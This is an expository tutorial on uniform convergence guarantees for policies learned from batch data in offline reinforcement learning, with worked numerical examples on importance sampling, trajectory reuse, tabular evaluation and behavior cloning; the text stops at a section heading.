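# Uniform convergence bounds as guarantees of near-optimality for policies learned from batch data

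## Learning a policy from a fixed batch of data, and what a guarantee about it says

Offline reinforcement learning, or batch reinforcement learning, is the problem of learning how to make a sequence of decisions from existing records. For example, a hospital has records of the treatment each past patient received at each visit and how the patient fared afterwards. A statistician has to use these records to find a rule for treating the next patient, without trying anything new on anyone. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025) argue in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* that most real applications are of this kind, because experiments in the real environment are often unsafe, illegal or costly.

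The standard method fits a function to the records by minimising a loss, which measures how badly the function fits, and then derives a decision rule from the fitted function. The loss on the records only estimates the loss on cases in general, and even if that general loss is small, the decisions may not be good. Uniform convergence bounds address the estimation error by limiting, with high probability, how far the estimated loss is from its true value for every function in a class at once. Further steps turn this into a bound on how much worse the learned rule can be than the best one. Each step needs its own assumptions.

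### States, actions and the Q-function

A patient with a chronic illness arrives with severe symptoms and sees a doctor twice. At each visit the doctor prescribes drug A or drug B. The *state* is everything that affects what happens next, here which visit it is and whether the symptoms are mild or severe. The drug is the *action*. After each visit comes a *reward*, a number between 0 and 1 that scores the patient's health over the following months. A *policy* π is a rule that picks an action in each state, and the *horizon* H is the number of decision stages, here two. The *return* J(π) is the expected total reward under π. The *suboptimality* of π is J(π*) − J(π), where π* is the best policy. Murphy (2005), in *A Generalization Error for Q-Learning*, used the same difference to measure error in clinical trials that randomise patients again each time they relapse.

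Suppose the two drugs work as follows.

| Visit | Symptoms | Drug | Reward | Chance of mild symptoms at visit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | severe | A | 0.5 | 25% |
| 1 | severe | B | 0.4 | 75% |
| 2 | mild | A | 0.8 | – |
| 2 | mild | B | 0.6 | – |
| 2 | severe | A | 0.2 | – |
| 2 | severe | B | 0.4 | – |

The best policy can be found by working backwards from visit 2. Nothing follows that visit, so the doctor should choose the drug with the larger immediate reward, which is A for mild symptoms (0.8) and B for severe ones (0.4). At visit 1, drug A gives an immediate reward of 0.5, then 0.8 with probability 0.25 or 0.4 with probability 0.75, for an expected total of 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.0. Drug B gives 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.1. The best policy therefore starts with B, even though A has the larger immediate reward, and a policy that starts with A has a suboptimality of at least 0.1, however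 well it handles visit 2.

These totals are values of a *Q-function*. For a policy π, the Q-function gives the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. Q* is the Q-function of the best policy. Knowing Q* is enough for a doctor to act optimally, by choosing the action with the largest Q* in each state. In the example, no rule can collect more than 0.8 or 0.4 at visit 2, depending on the state, so a rule that starts with A can total at most 1.0 and one that starts with B at most 1.1. Choosing the action with the largest Q* at each visit achieves 1.1. With more stages, the same argument applies from the last stage back to the first. The example has eight deterministic policies, but three comparisons were enough to find the best.

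Many problems have no natural last visit. The usual device is a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t. The total can then never exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). This ceiling is Vmax, and the same number 1/(1−γ) plays the part of the horizon. One backward step becomes the *Bellman operator* T, which turns any function f of states and actions into another:

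(Tf)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of f(s′, a′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the reward, s′ is the random next state and E is the average over it. The calculation for visit 1 applied this formula once, with γ = 1 and the rewards of visit 2 as f. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, state that Q* is the only function that T leaves unchanged, and that T shrinks distances. If two functions differ by at most d at every state and action, they differ by at most γd after T is applied to both. This is because taking the maximum over actions and then averaging over next states cannot increase the largest difference between the functions, and T then multiplies that difference by γ. Applying T repeatedly to any starting guess therefore leads to Q*. With γ = 0.9 and a guess between 0 and Vmax = 10, the error is at most 10 at the start and below 0.0003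 after 100 applications.

Computing T requires the transition probabilities, which a learner with only a batch of data does not have. The batch contains n transitions, each a record (s, a, r, s′) of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The state–action pairs come from a distribution μ, which depends on the habits of past doctors and the patients they saw. Theorists usually treat the transitions as independent draws. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, call this a standard simplification, since visits by the same patient are related.

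Learning from medical records relies on a stronger assumption, which Wang and Tom (2026) state in *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*. Given the recorded history, the past choice of treatment must be unrelated to how the patient would have fared under each option. If doctors gave drug B to patients who looked frail in ways the records omit, B will look worse than it is, and more records of the same kind will not correct the bias.

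Wang and Tom also demonstrate the backward calculation on simulated data from 500 patients, with two visits and one measurement per visit. They fit a regression for the outcome after visit 2, which yields the rule "treat if the measurement is below 312". They then fit a regression at visit 1 to predict the value that the first regression gives under this rule, which yields the rule "treat if below 204". The fitted functions predict an average outcome of 1,114 under the two rules, against an average of 999 in the data. But the rules come from those same functions, so we need some independent reason to believe the prediction.

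### Choosing a function by its error on a sample

The tools for this come from ordinary prediction, a simpler problem. Let F be a class of classifiers, functions that assign a label to a case. The true loss L(f) is the probability that f mislabels a new case, and the empirical loss L̂(f) is the share of n sample cases that f mislabels. *Empirical risk minimisation* means choosing the classifier f̂ in F with the smallest empirical loss.

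For one function, fixed before anyone looks at the data, Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap between the two losses. If the sample cases are independent draws from the same distribution as future cases, and the loss lies between 0 and 1, then

P( |L̂(f) − L(f)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives a margin of √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) that holds with probability at least 1−δ. With 10,000 samples and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.014.

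The inequality does not apply to f̂, because f̂ was chosen using the same sample. Suppose a million classifiers guess independently at random, each with a true error of 50%. On 10,000 cases, the lowest empirical error among them will be near 47.6%. That is 0.024 below the true error, well outside the margin of 0.014, and empirical risk minimisation selects that classifier. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives a more extreme case, in which the task is to predict from a student's ID number whether the student was born on an even or an odd day. There are 2n students, the sample has n draws, and F contains every possible assignment of "even" and "odd" to IDs. Some member of F therefore fits the sample perfectly. At least half of the students are outside the sample, and its predictions for them are no better than chance, so its expected true error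 is at least 25% while its empirical error is zero.

The repair is to ask for more: the margin should hold for every member of F at once, so that it no longer matters how the data led to the choice. The union bound delivers this. The chance that any of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their chances. Each f has its own bad event, a gap of ε or more, with a chance of at most 2 exp(−2nε²), and there are |F| of them. So the chance that even one function in the class strays by ε is at most 2|F| exp(−2nε²), and with probability at least 1−δ every f in F satisfies

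|L̂(f) − L(f)| ≤ √( ln(2|F|/δ) / (2n) ).

For a million classifiers, 10,000 samples and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is ln(40,000,000) ≈ 17.5 and the margin is about 0.03, roughly double the margin for testing a single function. The increase is small because the margin depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) interprets as the length of the description needed to identify the member the learner selected (about 20 bits for one in a million). For a class as rich as Seldin's, with 10,000 samples and 20,000 students, the margin is 0.83. That is too large to be useful, as it should be for a class that rich.

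Uniform convergence also implies that f̂ is nearly the best in its class. Let f° be the member of F with the smallest true loss, and let ε be the uniform margin. Then L(f̂) ≤ L̂(f̂) + ε ≤ L̂(f°) + ε ≤ L(f°) + 2ε, where the middle step holds because f̂ minimises the empirical loss. In the numerical case, the true loss of f̂ is within 0.06 of that of the best classifier among the million. If the loss ranges from 0 to b instead of 0 to 1, every margin is multiplied by b, which is why Vmax appears in bounds for sequential problems.

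Most classes used in practice are infinite because their members have real-valued weights, so a *covering number* replaces the count of functions. It is the number of representative functions needed so that every member of F lies within a chosen distance of one of them. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) applies the union bound to this finite set. The margin for the rest of F is slightly larger, to allow for each function's distance from its nearest representative. For linear functions with ten weights, where the weight vector and the input vector both have length at most 1, about 201¹⁰ functions cover the class to within 0.01, and the logarithm of that number is only 53. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and never changes by more than the prediction does, 10,000 samples give a margin of about 0.053 for the representatives and 0.073 for the whole class. Classifiers with a yes-or-no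 output need a different method, and Seldin counts the different ways the class can label the sample.

### What changes when predictions become decisions

Batch data from a sequential problem doesn't record which action was correct. A single photograph labeled "cat" is enough to score every classifier in the class, but a transition in a patient's record shows only what followed the drug the patient took. It doesn't show what would have followed the other drug, or the value of Q*. This also makes a learned policy hard to check. We can check a classifier by passing data through it, but as *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) points out, checking a policy requires off-policy evaluation, which means estimating the return of one policy from data that another policy produced.

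Actions also change later states. Suppose nine in ten past doctors started with drug A. Then only 30% of the visit 2 records concern mild symptoms, while under the best policy 75% of patients would have mild symptoms at that visit. A function can have a small average error over μ and still be badly wrong in the states the new policy reaches. Theorists measure this mismatch by the concentrability C, the largest ratio between how often some policy visits a state–action pair and how often the pair appears in the data. Drug B is given in a tenth of the first-visit records, but the best policy would give it at every first visit, so the ratio there is 10.

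Errors also pass from stage to stage. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, attributes this to the regression targets, which contain the learner's own estimates in place of observed values, so biases compound. In the two-visit problem, suppose the regression for visit 2 gives severe symptoms a value of 0.7 instead of 0.4. At visit 1, drug A then scores 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.525 = 1.225 and drug B scores 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.175 = 1.175. The learner chooses A, the wrong drug, even if its regression for visit 1 has no error.

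### Assumed and computable bounds

A *certificate* for a learned policy π̂ guarantees that, with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the data, J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ ε. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) surveys such results, usually called "probably approximately correct". The probability is over batches, not over patients. With δ = 0.05, the procedure may fail on up to one batch in twenty, and a hospital with a single batch cannot tell whether its batch is one of these. The return J is an average, so a small ε is compatible with poor results for some individuals.

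Much depends on where ε comes from. For the million classifiers, the true error of f̂ is at most its empirical error plus 0.03, and the statistician can work out every term: n, |F|, δ and the error on the sample. What remains to assume is that the sample is independent and resembles future cases. Bounds for sequential problems usually contain more. Jiang and Xie derive a typical one for the easier task of estimating the return of a given policy. Up to a constant factor, the error is at most

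Vmax/(1−γ) · √( C · ln(|F|/δ) / n ).

C cannot be computed from the data, because it depends on how often policies that nobody has run would visit each state. The derivation also needs Bellman completeness, the condition that applying the Bellman operator to a function in F gives another function in F, and Steier notes that this can rarely be checked in practice. The bound is therefore conditional on assumptions about C and F. It still shows how the error scales (four times the data halves it), but its numerical value is only as good as the guess for C. Steier uses the term "policy certificate" only for a bound on suboptimality computed from the data, and advises deploying a policy only once that bound falls below the tolerance.

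Later bounds can be compared on a single example with rewards in [0,1], γ = 0.9 (so Vmax = 10), a class F of a million functions, δ = 0.05, C = 10, and 100 iterations of the backward step. With its unstated constant set to 1, Jiang and Xie's formula gives an error of 100 · √(168/n). At 10,000 transitions, the sample size that was enough to estimate the error rates of a million classifiers to within 0.03, this is about 13, more than the largest possible return. Reducing it to 1, a tenth of the range, takes about 1.7 million transitions.

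## Bounds that hold for every policy in a class

The formula from Jiang and Xie that gave a requirement of 1.7 million transitions uses a class F of Q-functions and depends on Bellman completeness and a guess at C. A more direct method treats the policies themselves as the hypotheses. The learner fixes a class Π of policies, estimates the return of each one from the records, and picks the policy with the highest estimate. Classifiers are chosen the same way, but accurate estimates are harder to get for policies.

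Each record here is one patient's whole trajectory, from the first state to the last reward, and n is the number of trajectories rather than single transitions.

### From accurate estimates to a good policy

Write Ĵ(π) for the estimate of J(π), and suppose that the two differ by at most ε for every policy in Π. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest estimate and π° the policy in Π with the highest true return. Then

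J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − ε ≥ Ĵ(π°) − ε ≥ J(π°) − 2ε.

The same argument is used for classifiers, except that here we choose the policy with the highest estimate instead of the classifier with the smallest loss. It shows that the value of π̂ is within 2ε of the value of π°, the best policy in the class. The factor 2 cannot be removed without further assumptions, because the estimate for π̂ may be too high by ε while the estimate for π° is too low by ε.

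If the search stops early, at a policy whose estimate is ε′ below the highest, the same argument shows that the policy's return is within 2ε + ε′ of the best in Π. The estimated return is also correct to within ε for any other policy in Π that a user might prefer, perhaps a simpler rule that doctors would accept.

The comparison is with π°, not with the best policy overall, so if Π contains only poor policies, π̂ will be poor too. Theorists call this kind of guarantee agnostic. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) studies how much data it requires when the learner knows nothing about the problem except the class Π.

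The argument uses ε twice, once for π° and once for π̂. Hoeffding's inequality for a single function is enough for π°, which does not depend on the data. Only π̂ requires the estimate to be accurate for every policy that could have had the highest estimated value. The number of such policies matters a good deal when there are few states.

### Reweighting recorded trajectories

Importance sampling estimates the return of a policy that nobody has followed. Let π_D be the policy behind the records, with π_D(a|s) the probability that it picks action a in state s. The probability of a trajectory under π_D is a product of two kinds of factors: the probabilities of the doctor's choices, and the probabilities of the patient's starting state and responses. Under a new policy π the first kind changes and the second does not. In the ratio of the two probabilities, everything about the patient therefore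 cancels, which leaves the weight

w = [π(a₁|s₁)/π_D(a₁|s₁)] · [π(a₂|s₂)/π_D(a₂|s₂)] · … · [π(a_H|s_H)/π_D(a_H|s_H)].

The estimate Ĵ(π) is the average, over the n trajectories, of w times the total reward. Its expected value is J(π), because multiplying each trajectory's probability under π_D by w gives its probability under π. This requires only that π_D gives a nonzero probability to every action that π might take.

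In the two-visit example, suppose that past doctors flipped a coin at each visit. The best policy prescribes B first, then A for mild symptoms and B for severe ones. A quarter of the patients received those prescriptions and have a weight of 2 · 2 = 4, and the others have a weight of 0. Of the matching patients, 75% had mild symptoms at visit 2 and a return of 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, and the rest had a return of 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. The estimate is the average weighted return, ¼ · 4 · (0.75 · 1.2 + 0.25 · 0.8) = 1.1. This is the policy's correct return, and the estimate uses neither the reward table nor the transition probabilities.

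The price is in the variance. Let C_A be the largest value of π(a|s)/π_D(a|s). The weight can be as large as C_A multiplied by itself H times, and Hoeffding's margin would grow in proportion. But large weights are rare. The weight has an average of 1 over the logged trajectories, so the average of its square is at most its largest value, C_A^H. The variance of a single term is then at most Vmax² · C_A^H, and Bernstein's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's that uses the variance, brings the factor under the square root. This is Jiang and Xie's argument for one policy. With a union bound over Π, and once n is well above C_A^H · ln(|Π|/δ), every policy in the class satisfies, up to a constant factor,

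|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ Vmax · √( C_A^H · ln(|Π|/δ) / n ).

A user who knows π_D can compute every term on the right except the constant, which comes from Bernstein's inequality. The bound does not require assuming Bellman completeness or guessing a concentrability coefficient. However, C_A^H grows exponentially with the horizon H. If the logging policy chooses between two actions uniformly at random and π is deterministic, C_A is 2, so C_A^H is 1,024 for 10 stages and about 10¹⁵ for 50.

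With a million policies, δ = 0.05, Vmax = 10 and the constant set to 1 as before, an error of 1 over 10 stages requires about 1.7 million trajectories. The running example, with γ = 0.9, has no last stage, but cutting the trajectories off after 29 stages loses at most half a unit of return. Estimating the return from those 29 stages to within another half unit takes about 3.6 trillion trajectories.

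Doctors might choose between two treatments by flipping a fair coin at each of H stages. On average, only one trajectory in 2^H then agrees with a given deterministic policy at every stage, and the others have weight 0. With 10,000 trajectories of 10 stages, about ten agree with each policy. With 50 stages, very likely none agrees with any of a million policies fixed in advance. Every estimate is then 0, and the learner has no basis for choosing among the policies.

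Refinements such as dividing by the sum of the weights or subtracting a rough prediction of the return leave this overall dependence in place, according to Jiang and Xie. The factor stays small only for policies close to the logging policy. For example, if no ratio exceeds 1.02, the factor over 50 stages is at most 2.7.

The method works well with a single stage because there are no factors to multiply across stages. For a million one-visit treatment rules, two drugs assigned by coin flip and rewards between 0 and 1, 10,000 patients give a margin of about 0.06 with the constant set to 1, which is not much worse than the 0.03 for classifiers. One-stage problems, called contextual bandits, arise in choosing which item to show a website visitor, and companies use importance sampling for them. Jiang and Xie note that operators often add a little random exploration so that the logs remain usable.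 If 10% of decisions are random among ten items, every item has a probability of at least 1%, and C_A is at most 100.

Importance sampling also does not require the Markov assumption that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. The probabilities of the patient's responses cancel from the ratio, even if the responses depend on the whole history or on something nobody measured. The policy only has to base its choices on recorded history. The method does need the correct logging probabilities given that history. A randomized trial supplies them, but ordinary hospital records do not, and unrecorded reasons for past prescriptions distort the weights just as they distort a regression.

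The same property makes importance sampling inefficient. Jiang and Xie give the example of a problem with one state and two actions, where averaging the rewards of each action is enough to evaluate any policy. Importance sampling instead treats each of the 2^H action sequences as a separate case, so its variance is exponential in H.

### Reusing simulated trajectories

*Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 1999) describes the underlying difficulty as one of reusing data. A labeled photograph can be used to evaluate every classifier, but a trajectory generated by one policy is of little use for testing another, because the two policies soon choose different actions. If each policy were run separately, the amount of data needed would grow in proportion to the number of policies rather than its logarithm.

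Their first solution assumes a simulator that returns a random next state and reward for any state and action. With two actions, they call it once for each action at the starting state, then once for each action at both resulting states, and so on down to stage H. Any deterministic policy follows exactly one path through the resulting *trajectory tree*, and the return along that path is one sample of the policy's return. For a fixed policy, the samples from different trees are independent, so Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound apply just as they did for classifiers. With a million policies, Vmax = 10 and δ = 0.05, 875 trees are enough to estimate every return to within 1. The exponential factor is now in the size of each tree. For 10 stages, a tree takes 2,046 simulator calls and all 875 take about 1.8 million. For 50 stages, they would take about 2 · 10¹⁸.

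The argument extends to infinite classes through the VC dimension d, the largest number of situations in which the policies in Π can produce every possible pattern of actions. Two policies can have different returns on a set of m trees only if they choose differently at some node, and there are about m · 2^H nodes. At most about (e · m · 2^H / d)^d policies can therefore be distinguished. The logarithm of that number grows only in proportion to d · H, so the number of trees needed still grows slowly and does not depend on the number of states. This is why the method applies to very large problems.

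The second solution needs no control over the simulator, only trajectories generated by random actions, which is the same position as the hospital with coin-flipping doctors. To evaluate π, Kearns and colleagues keep the trajectories in which every action matches what π would have done, and average their returns. The kept trajectories have exactly the distribution that π itself would generate. The proof then has two parts. If there are enough trajectories overall, every policy in Π keeps at least half of the expected share of 1 in 2^H. Given that, Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound control the averages. For two actions, it is enough that n exceeds

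2^(H+3) · (Vmax/ε)² · ln(2|Π|/δ).

For 10 stages and ε = 1, this is about 14 million trajectories. The estimator is a form of importance sampling, with weights of 2^H or 0 divided by their sum, so the exponential factor should be expected to appear again.

In *PEGASUS*, Ng and Jordan (2013, originally from 2000) removed the exponential factor by assuming a stronger simulator. Most simulators compute the next state from the current state, the action and some random numbers. If the simulator takes these numbers as an input, the learner can draw them in advance. A *scenario* consists of a starting state and one random number for each stage. Each policy has one definite return on a given scenario, and the learner reuses the same scenarios for all policies. A scenario is in effect a compressed trajectory tree in which all branches at the same depth share a random number. Since a policy follows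 only one branch, the sharing does not affect the argument for a fixed policy, and the union bound applies as before.

In the running example, 875 scenarios replace 875 trees, and for 50 stages they contain 43,750 random numbers. This reduces what the learner must store and sample, but the simulator still has to run once per scenario for each policy that the search tries. Trying all million policies on 10 stages would take 8.75 billion simulator calls, more than building the trees would take. The method is worthwhile when the horizon is long or when the search tries far fewer policies than the class contains.

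In a test on a simulated bicycle, ten policies with continuous control of steering and balance were each tuned on 30 scenarios of 500 steps. The goal was one kilometer away, and the policies' median riding distances ranged from 0.995 to 1.07 km. The best-known earlier method typically rode about 7 km. These results are far better than the theory guarantees for 30 scenarios, so the bound describes the method's worst case and is not a guide to how many scenarios to use.

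With infinitely many actions, the uniform bound can fail even for a very simple class. In Ng and Jordan's counterexample, each policy always takes the same action, and every action leads to a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability. The simulator assigns −1 to a different set of random numbers for each action. For any finite set of scenarios, some action's set contains none of the sampled numbers, so that action has an estimated return of 1 and a true return of 0. The problem would disappear if the simulator used the same set for every action, although the reward probabilities would be identical. Uniform convergence here therefore depends on how the simulator is written, and the positive result for infinitely many actions requires, among other things, that the simulated next state varies smoothly.

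A hospital can't replay a patient with the same random numbers and a different drug, so this solution isn't available for batch data, nor is it generally available to a learner with an ordinary simulator. Li shows that the amount of data needed for agnostic learning with such a simulator depends on a property of Π called the spanning capacity. Roughly, this is the largest number of state–action pairs that the policies in Π can reach at a single stage of some deterministic problem. It can be exponential in the horizon. Li also constructs a problem that is easy by the usual measures of coverage and that a method based on Q-functions could solve, and proves that any method given only the policy class still needs exponentially many samples. The exponential factor is therefore partly a result of assuming so little.

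### Uniform evaluation with few states

Jiang and Xie's one-state example suggests assuming instead that the state contains everything relevant. Every record that includes a given state and action is then informative about every policy that reaches that state and takes that action, whatever happened earlier.

Yin, Bai and Wang (2020), in *Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, derive uniform convergence bounds for problems with a finite number of states S and actions A. For each stage, state and action, their method counts how often each next state followed and averages the rewards. These counts and averages define an estimated model of the problem. The estimate for any policy is its expected return in that model, calculated by simple arithmetic.

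The counts are reliable only where there are enough records. This depends on d_m, the smallest nonzero probability with which the logging policy visits a state–action pair at a given stage. The theory also assumes that the logging policy reaches every state that any policy could reach. In the two-visit example, where nine in ten doctors start with drug A and the choice between the drugs at visit 2 is even, d_m is 0.1. Its inverse, 10, serves as the concentrability C. If doctors instead gave drug B to only one in fifty patients with mild symptoms at visit 2, d_m would fall to 0.006. The probabilities at each stage sum to 1, so when the logging policy covers every pair, 1/d_m is at least S · A. A problem with many states therefore needs many records, however good those records are.

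The table gives the number of trajectories needed for an error of ε, leaving out constants and logarithms. The last column is for 100 states, two actions, 10 stages, ε = 1 and the best possible d_m of 1/200.

| Policies for which the estimate must hold | Trajectories needed | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed policy | H² / (d_m ε²) | 20,000 |
| Those close to the estimated optimum | H³ / (d_m ε²) | 200,000 |
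| All deterministic policies | H³ S / (d_m ε²) | 20 million |
| All policies, including randomized ones | H⁴ S / (d_m ε²) | 200 million |

No entry in the table is exponential in H. With 50 stages, the bound in the second row requires 25 million trajectories, while importance sampling would need around 10¹⁸. Yin and colleagues also improve on the older simulation lemma, which implies a bound of H⁴S²/(d_m ε²) trajectories for all policies.

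The third row follows from the first by a union bound. A deterministic policy makes a separate choice in each state at each stage, so there are A^(HS) such policies, and the logarithm of that number is H · S · ln A. Multiplying the first row by H · S gives the third.

The second row concerns policies whose values in the estimated model are within √H/S (about 0.03 in the example) of the highest, at every state and stage. A user can check from the data whether a given policy qualifies. The factor S has disappeared. The explanation starts from the error of an estimated return, which is a sum of terms of the form (P̂ − P)V, where P̂ is the estimated distribution of the next state, P the true one, and V the value of each next state. If V does not depend on the records that produced P̂, each term is the error of an ordinary average and shrinks at the usual rate. With 10,000 records from the same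 state and action and 1,000 equally likely next states, the typical error for a fixed V between 0 and 1 is at most 0.005.

When the bound must hold for all policies, V may depend on those records. Yin and Wang explain this with a two-stage problem in *Optimal Uniform OPE and Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The policy's choices at the second stage determine which states have a high value, so some policy has a high value in exactly the states that appear too often in the records and a low value in the rest. For that policy, the errors of all 1,000 estimated probabilities add up to about 0.13, some 25 times more than when they cancel. A better proof would not remove this gap, because Yin and Wang prove that, for problems whose transition probabilities are the same at every stage, any method that estimates a model needs at least H²S/(d_m ε²) trajectories to cover all policies. Covering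 only the policies near the estimated optimum takes H²/(d_m ε²).

A learner that picks the estimated optimum cannot choose V in this way. If each stage has its own transition probabilities, the estimated optimal value at a stage depends only on records from that stage and later ones, so it is independent of the records of transitions into the stage. This independence covers the estimated optimum, and policies close to it differ too little to matter. If all stages share the same probabilities, the independence fails, and Yin and Wang restore it with a leave-one-out style argument.

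The bound in the second row also has the best possible order for learning, since Yin and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order, H³/(d_m ε²), for finding a near-optimal policy. In a simulation with two states, two actions and 2,048 trajectories, the error for a fixed policy grew in proportion to H and the suboptimality of the learned policy in proportion to H^1.5, consistent with the theoretical rates. A user who only wants a good policy therefore doesn't need a guarantee for all policies. The extra factor of S is useful only if the user also wants trustworthy estimates for policies from other sources. Both versions still require the logging policy to visit every reachable state and action, an assumption that pessimism relaxes.

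### Imitating an expert

Sometimes the records come from an expert and the aim is to match the expert's return, in which case the records need not include rewards. *Behavior cloning* treats this problem as classification and looks for a policy in Π that predicts the expert's action in each recorded state. Let π_E be the expert's policy, which need not be optimal. Suppose the total reward of a trajectory lies between 0 and R, where R = H if the reward at each stage is between 0 and 1.

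Ross and Bagnell published the standard analysis in 2010, and Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, restate it in two steps. Let L(π) be the probability that π disagrees with the expert in a state that the expert visits, averaged over the stages. If the expert is deterministic and belongs to Π, uniform convergence gives L(π̂) of at most about ln(|Π|/δ)/n. The rate is 1/n instead of 1/√n because a member of the class, the expert, has no error at all. In the second step, the chance of at least one disagreement in a trajectory is at most H · L(π̂), and a disagreement can cost at most R. The loss of return is therefore at most about

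R · H · ln(|Π|/δ) / n,

which is quadratic in the horizon when R = H. The second step can't be improved in general. Consider a policy that errs with probability L at each stage and falls, after its first error, into a state with no further reward. It loses about H²L/2. With L = 0.001, that is about 1.25 for 50 stages and about 5 for 100.

For a long time researchers took this to mean that copying recorded behavior was inherently flawed, and that the expert should instead correct the learner while it acts. Foster and colleagues show that much of the problem lies in the analysis and the choice of loss. They use the *logarithmic loss*, the sum of ln(1/π(a|s)) over the recorded state-action pairs, also the usual loss for training language models.

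When every policy in Π is deterministic, the learner keeps only policies that match every recorded action, because a single disagreement gives infinite log loss. If a policy disagrees with the expert somewhere in a trajectory with probability ρ, it matches all n independent trajectories with probability (1 − ρ)^n, which is at most exp(−ρn). By a union bound over Π, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the learner keeps has ρ of at most ln(|Π|/δ)/n. The learned policy and the expert visit the same states with the same probabilities until they first disagree, so the loss of return is at most R · ρ, or R · ln(|Π|/δ)/n. This argument counts a trajectory as wrong once, however many mistakes it contains, whereas the older argument bounds the error at a typical stage and then adds it up over all H stages.

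Randomized policies need a softer notion of disagreement. The probability of a whole trajectory under π is a product of the action probabilities and the transition probabilities, and the latter are the same for every π. Minimizing the log loss is therefore the same as choosing the policy under which the recorded trajectories are most likely. A classical result on maximum likelihood then limits the squared Hellinger distance between the trajectory distributions of π̂ and the expert. This distance is 0 if two distributions coincide and 2 if they have nothing in common. With probability at least 1 − δ it is at most 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n, and for a deterministic expert the loss of return is at most 4R times the distance. Together, Foster and colleagues obtain

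J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n.

With a million policies, δ = 0.05, H = 50 stages, R = 50 and 10,000 expert trajectories, the bound is 0.7. An extra factor of H would raise it to 35, out of a possible 50. Unlike the bound for importance sampling, the bound has no exponential factor, because the expert's trajectories already cover the behavior the learner is trying to imitate.

The result requires that the expert belong to Π and that ln|Π| not grow with the horizon H. The second condition holds if the same rule, or the same set of weights, applies at every stage. If Π allows a separate rule for each stage, ln|Π| is proportional to H and the quadratic growth returns, which no method that learns from recordings alone can avoid. In such a class, an expert who corrects the learner during training can help, provided that no single wrong action causes a large loss. With shared weights, these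 corrections help much less. Foster and colleagues give a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which any method, with or without access to the expert during training, loses at least a constant times H/n.

The expert must also be deterministic. If the expert randomizes, the error has a term that shrinks only as 1/√n, multiplied by the standard deviation of the return due to the expert's random choices. This standard deviation can be as large as R. With rewards at every stage, the number of trajectories needed can then grow with H² again, and a matching lower bound shows that this is not an artifact of the proof. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with the total reward rescaled to not grow with the horizon, the loss of return stayed flat or fell slightly as the horizon grew. Results for language generation were similar but less clear.

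The argument fails for a different reason when actions are continuous. A learned steering angle never exactly equals the expert's, so the chance of at least one disagreement is 1 from the start. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in this setting the error of simple imitation methods can grow exponentially with the horizon, even if the error on the expert's own states is as small as in ordinary prediction.

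The condition that the expert belongs to Π is perhaps the least realistic. A robot may have to copy a human who sees more than its cameras do, and a small model may have to copy a large one. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) treats an expert outside Π as the standard case. Because the true reward function is unknown, it aims for a policy that does well under any reward function in a given class.

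The log loss is sensitive to rare mismatches. Suppose one policy in Π matches the expert perfectly except in one trajectory in a thousand, where the expert takes an action to which the policy gives probability 0. A sample of 10,000 trajectories will almost certainly include such a case, which makes the policy's log loss infinite. Minimizing the log loss will then favor any policy, however poor, that gives every recorded action positive probability.

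Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, measure the damage by an approximation factor, which is the learned policy's squared Hellinger distance from the expert, given unlimited data, divided by that of the best policy in Π. They prove that the factor for the log loss can grow in proportion to H even when no policy gives an action a very small probability, and that it is infinite in the worst case. If the best policy's squared distance is 0.001 and there are 50 stages, the learned policy's may be on the order of 0.05.

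They also prove that the data contain enough information to do better. An estimator from the statistical literature, which compares pairs of policies on whole trajectories, has a constant factor that doesn't depend on the horizon. But it requires solving a min-max problem over Π, which is impractical for large classes. Smoothing the log loss reduces the factor to roughly H, but requires knowing the probabilities of the expert's actions. In general, no loss that sums separate terms for each stage can do better than that. The likelihood argument avoids stage-by-stage accounting when the expert is in the class, but not when the expert is outside it.

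Rohatgi and colleagues study a simple family of models in which the logarithm of each action's probability is linear in known features, up to normalization. They show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm for this family can make the factor grow much more slowly than a power of H. With two actions, a polynomial-time algorithm can divide the factor by any fixed constant, but larger constants require more computation.

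*Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies the same problem for a learner that may stop partway, because the environment at deployment can respond differently from the one in the records. For deterministic policies, it measures distance from the expert as the probability of departing from the expert at least once in a trajectory, using the larger of the probabilities in the two environments. The basic method keeps only policies that match every record, as in the short argument above, and this set may not contain the expert if Π does not. The extended version allows disagreements with the records but penalizes each one, so its guarantee weakens gradually as the distance between the expert and the best policy in Π grows.

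## One regression step of fitted Q-iteration

Unlike importance sampling and behavior cloning, which choose directly among policies, most batch methods choose among Q-functions. The learner picks a function f from a class F, and the learned policy takes the action that maximizes f in each state. The data are again n single transitions. None of them contains the value of Q*, so f has no obvious regression target.

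### Why minimising the Bellman error directly fails

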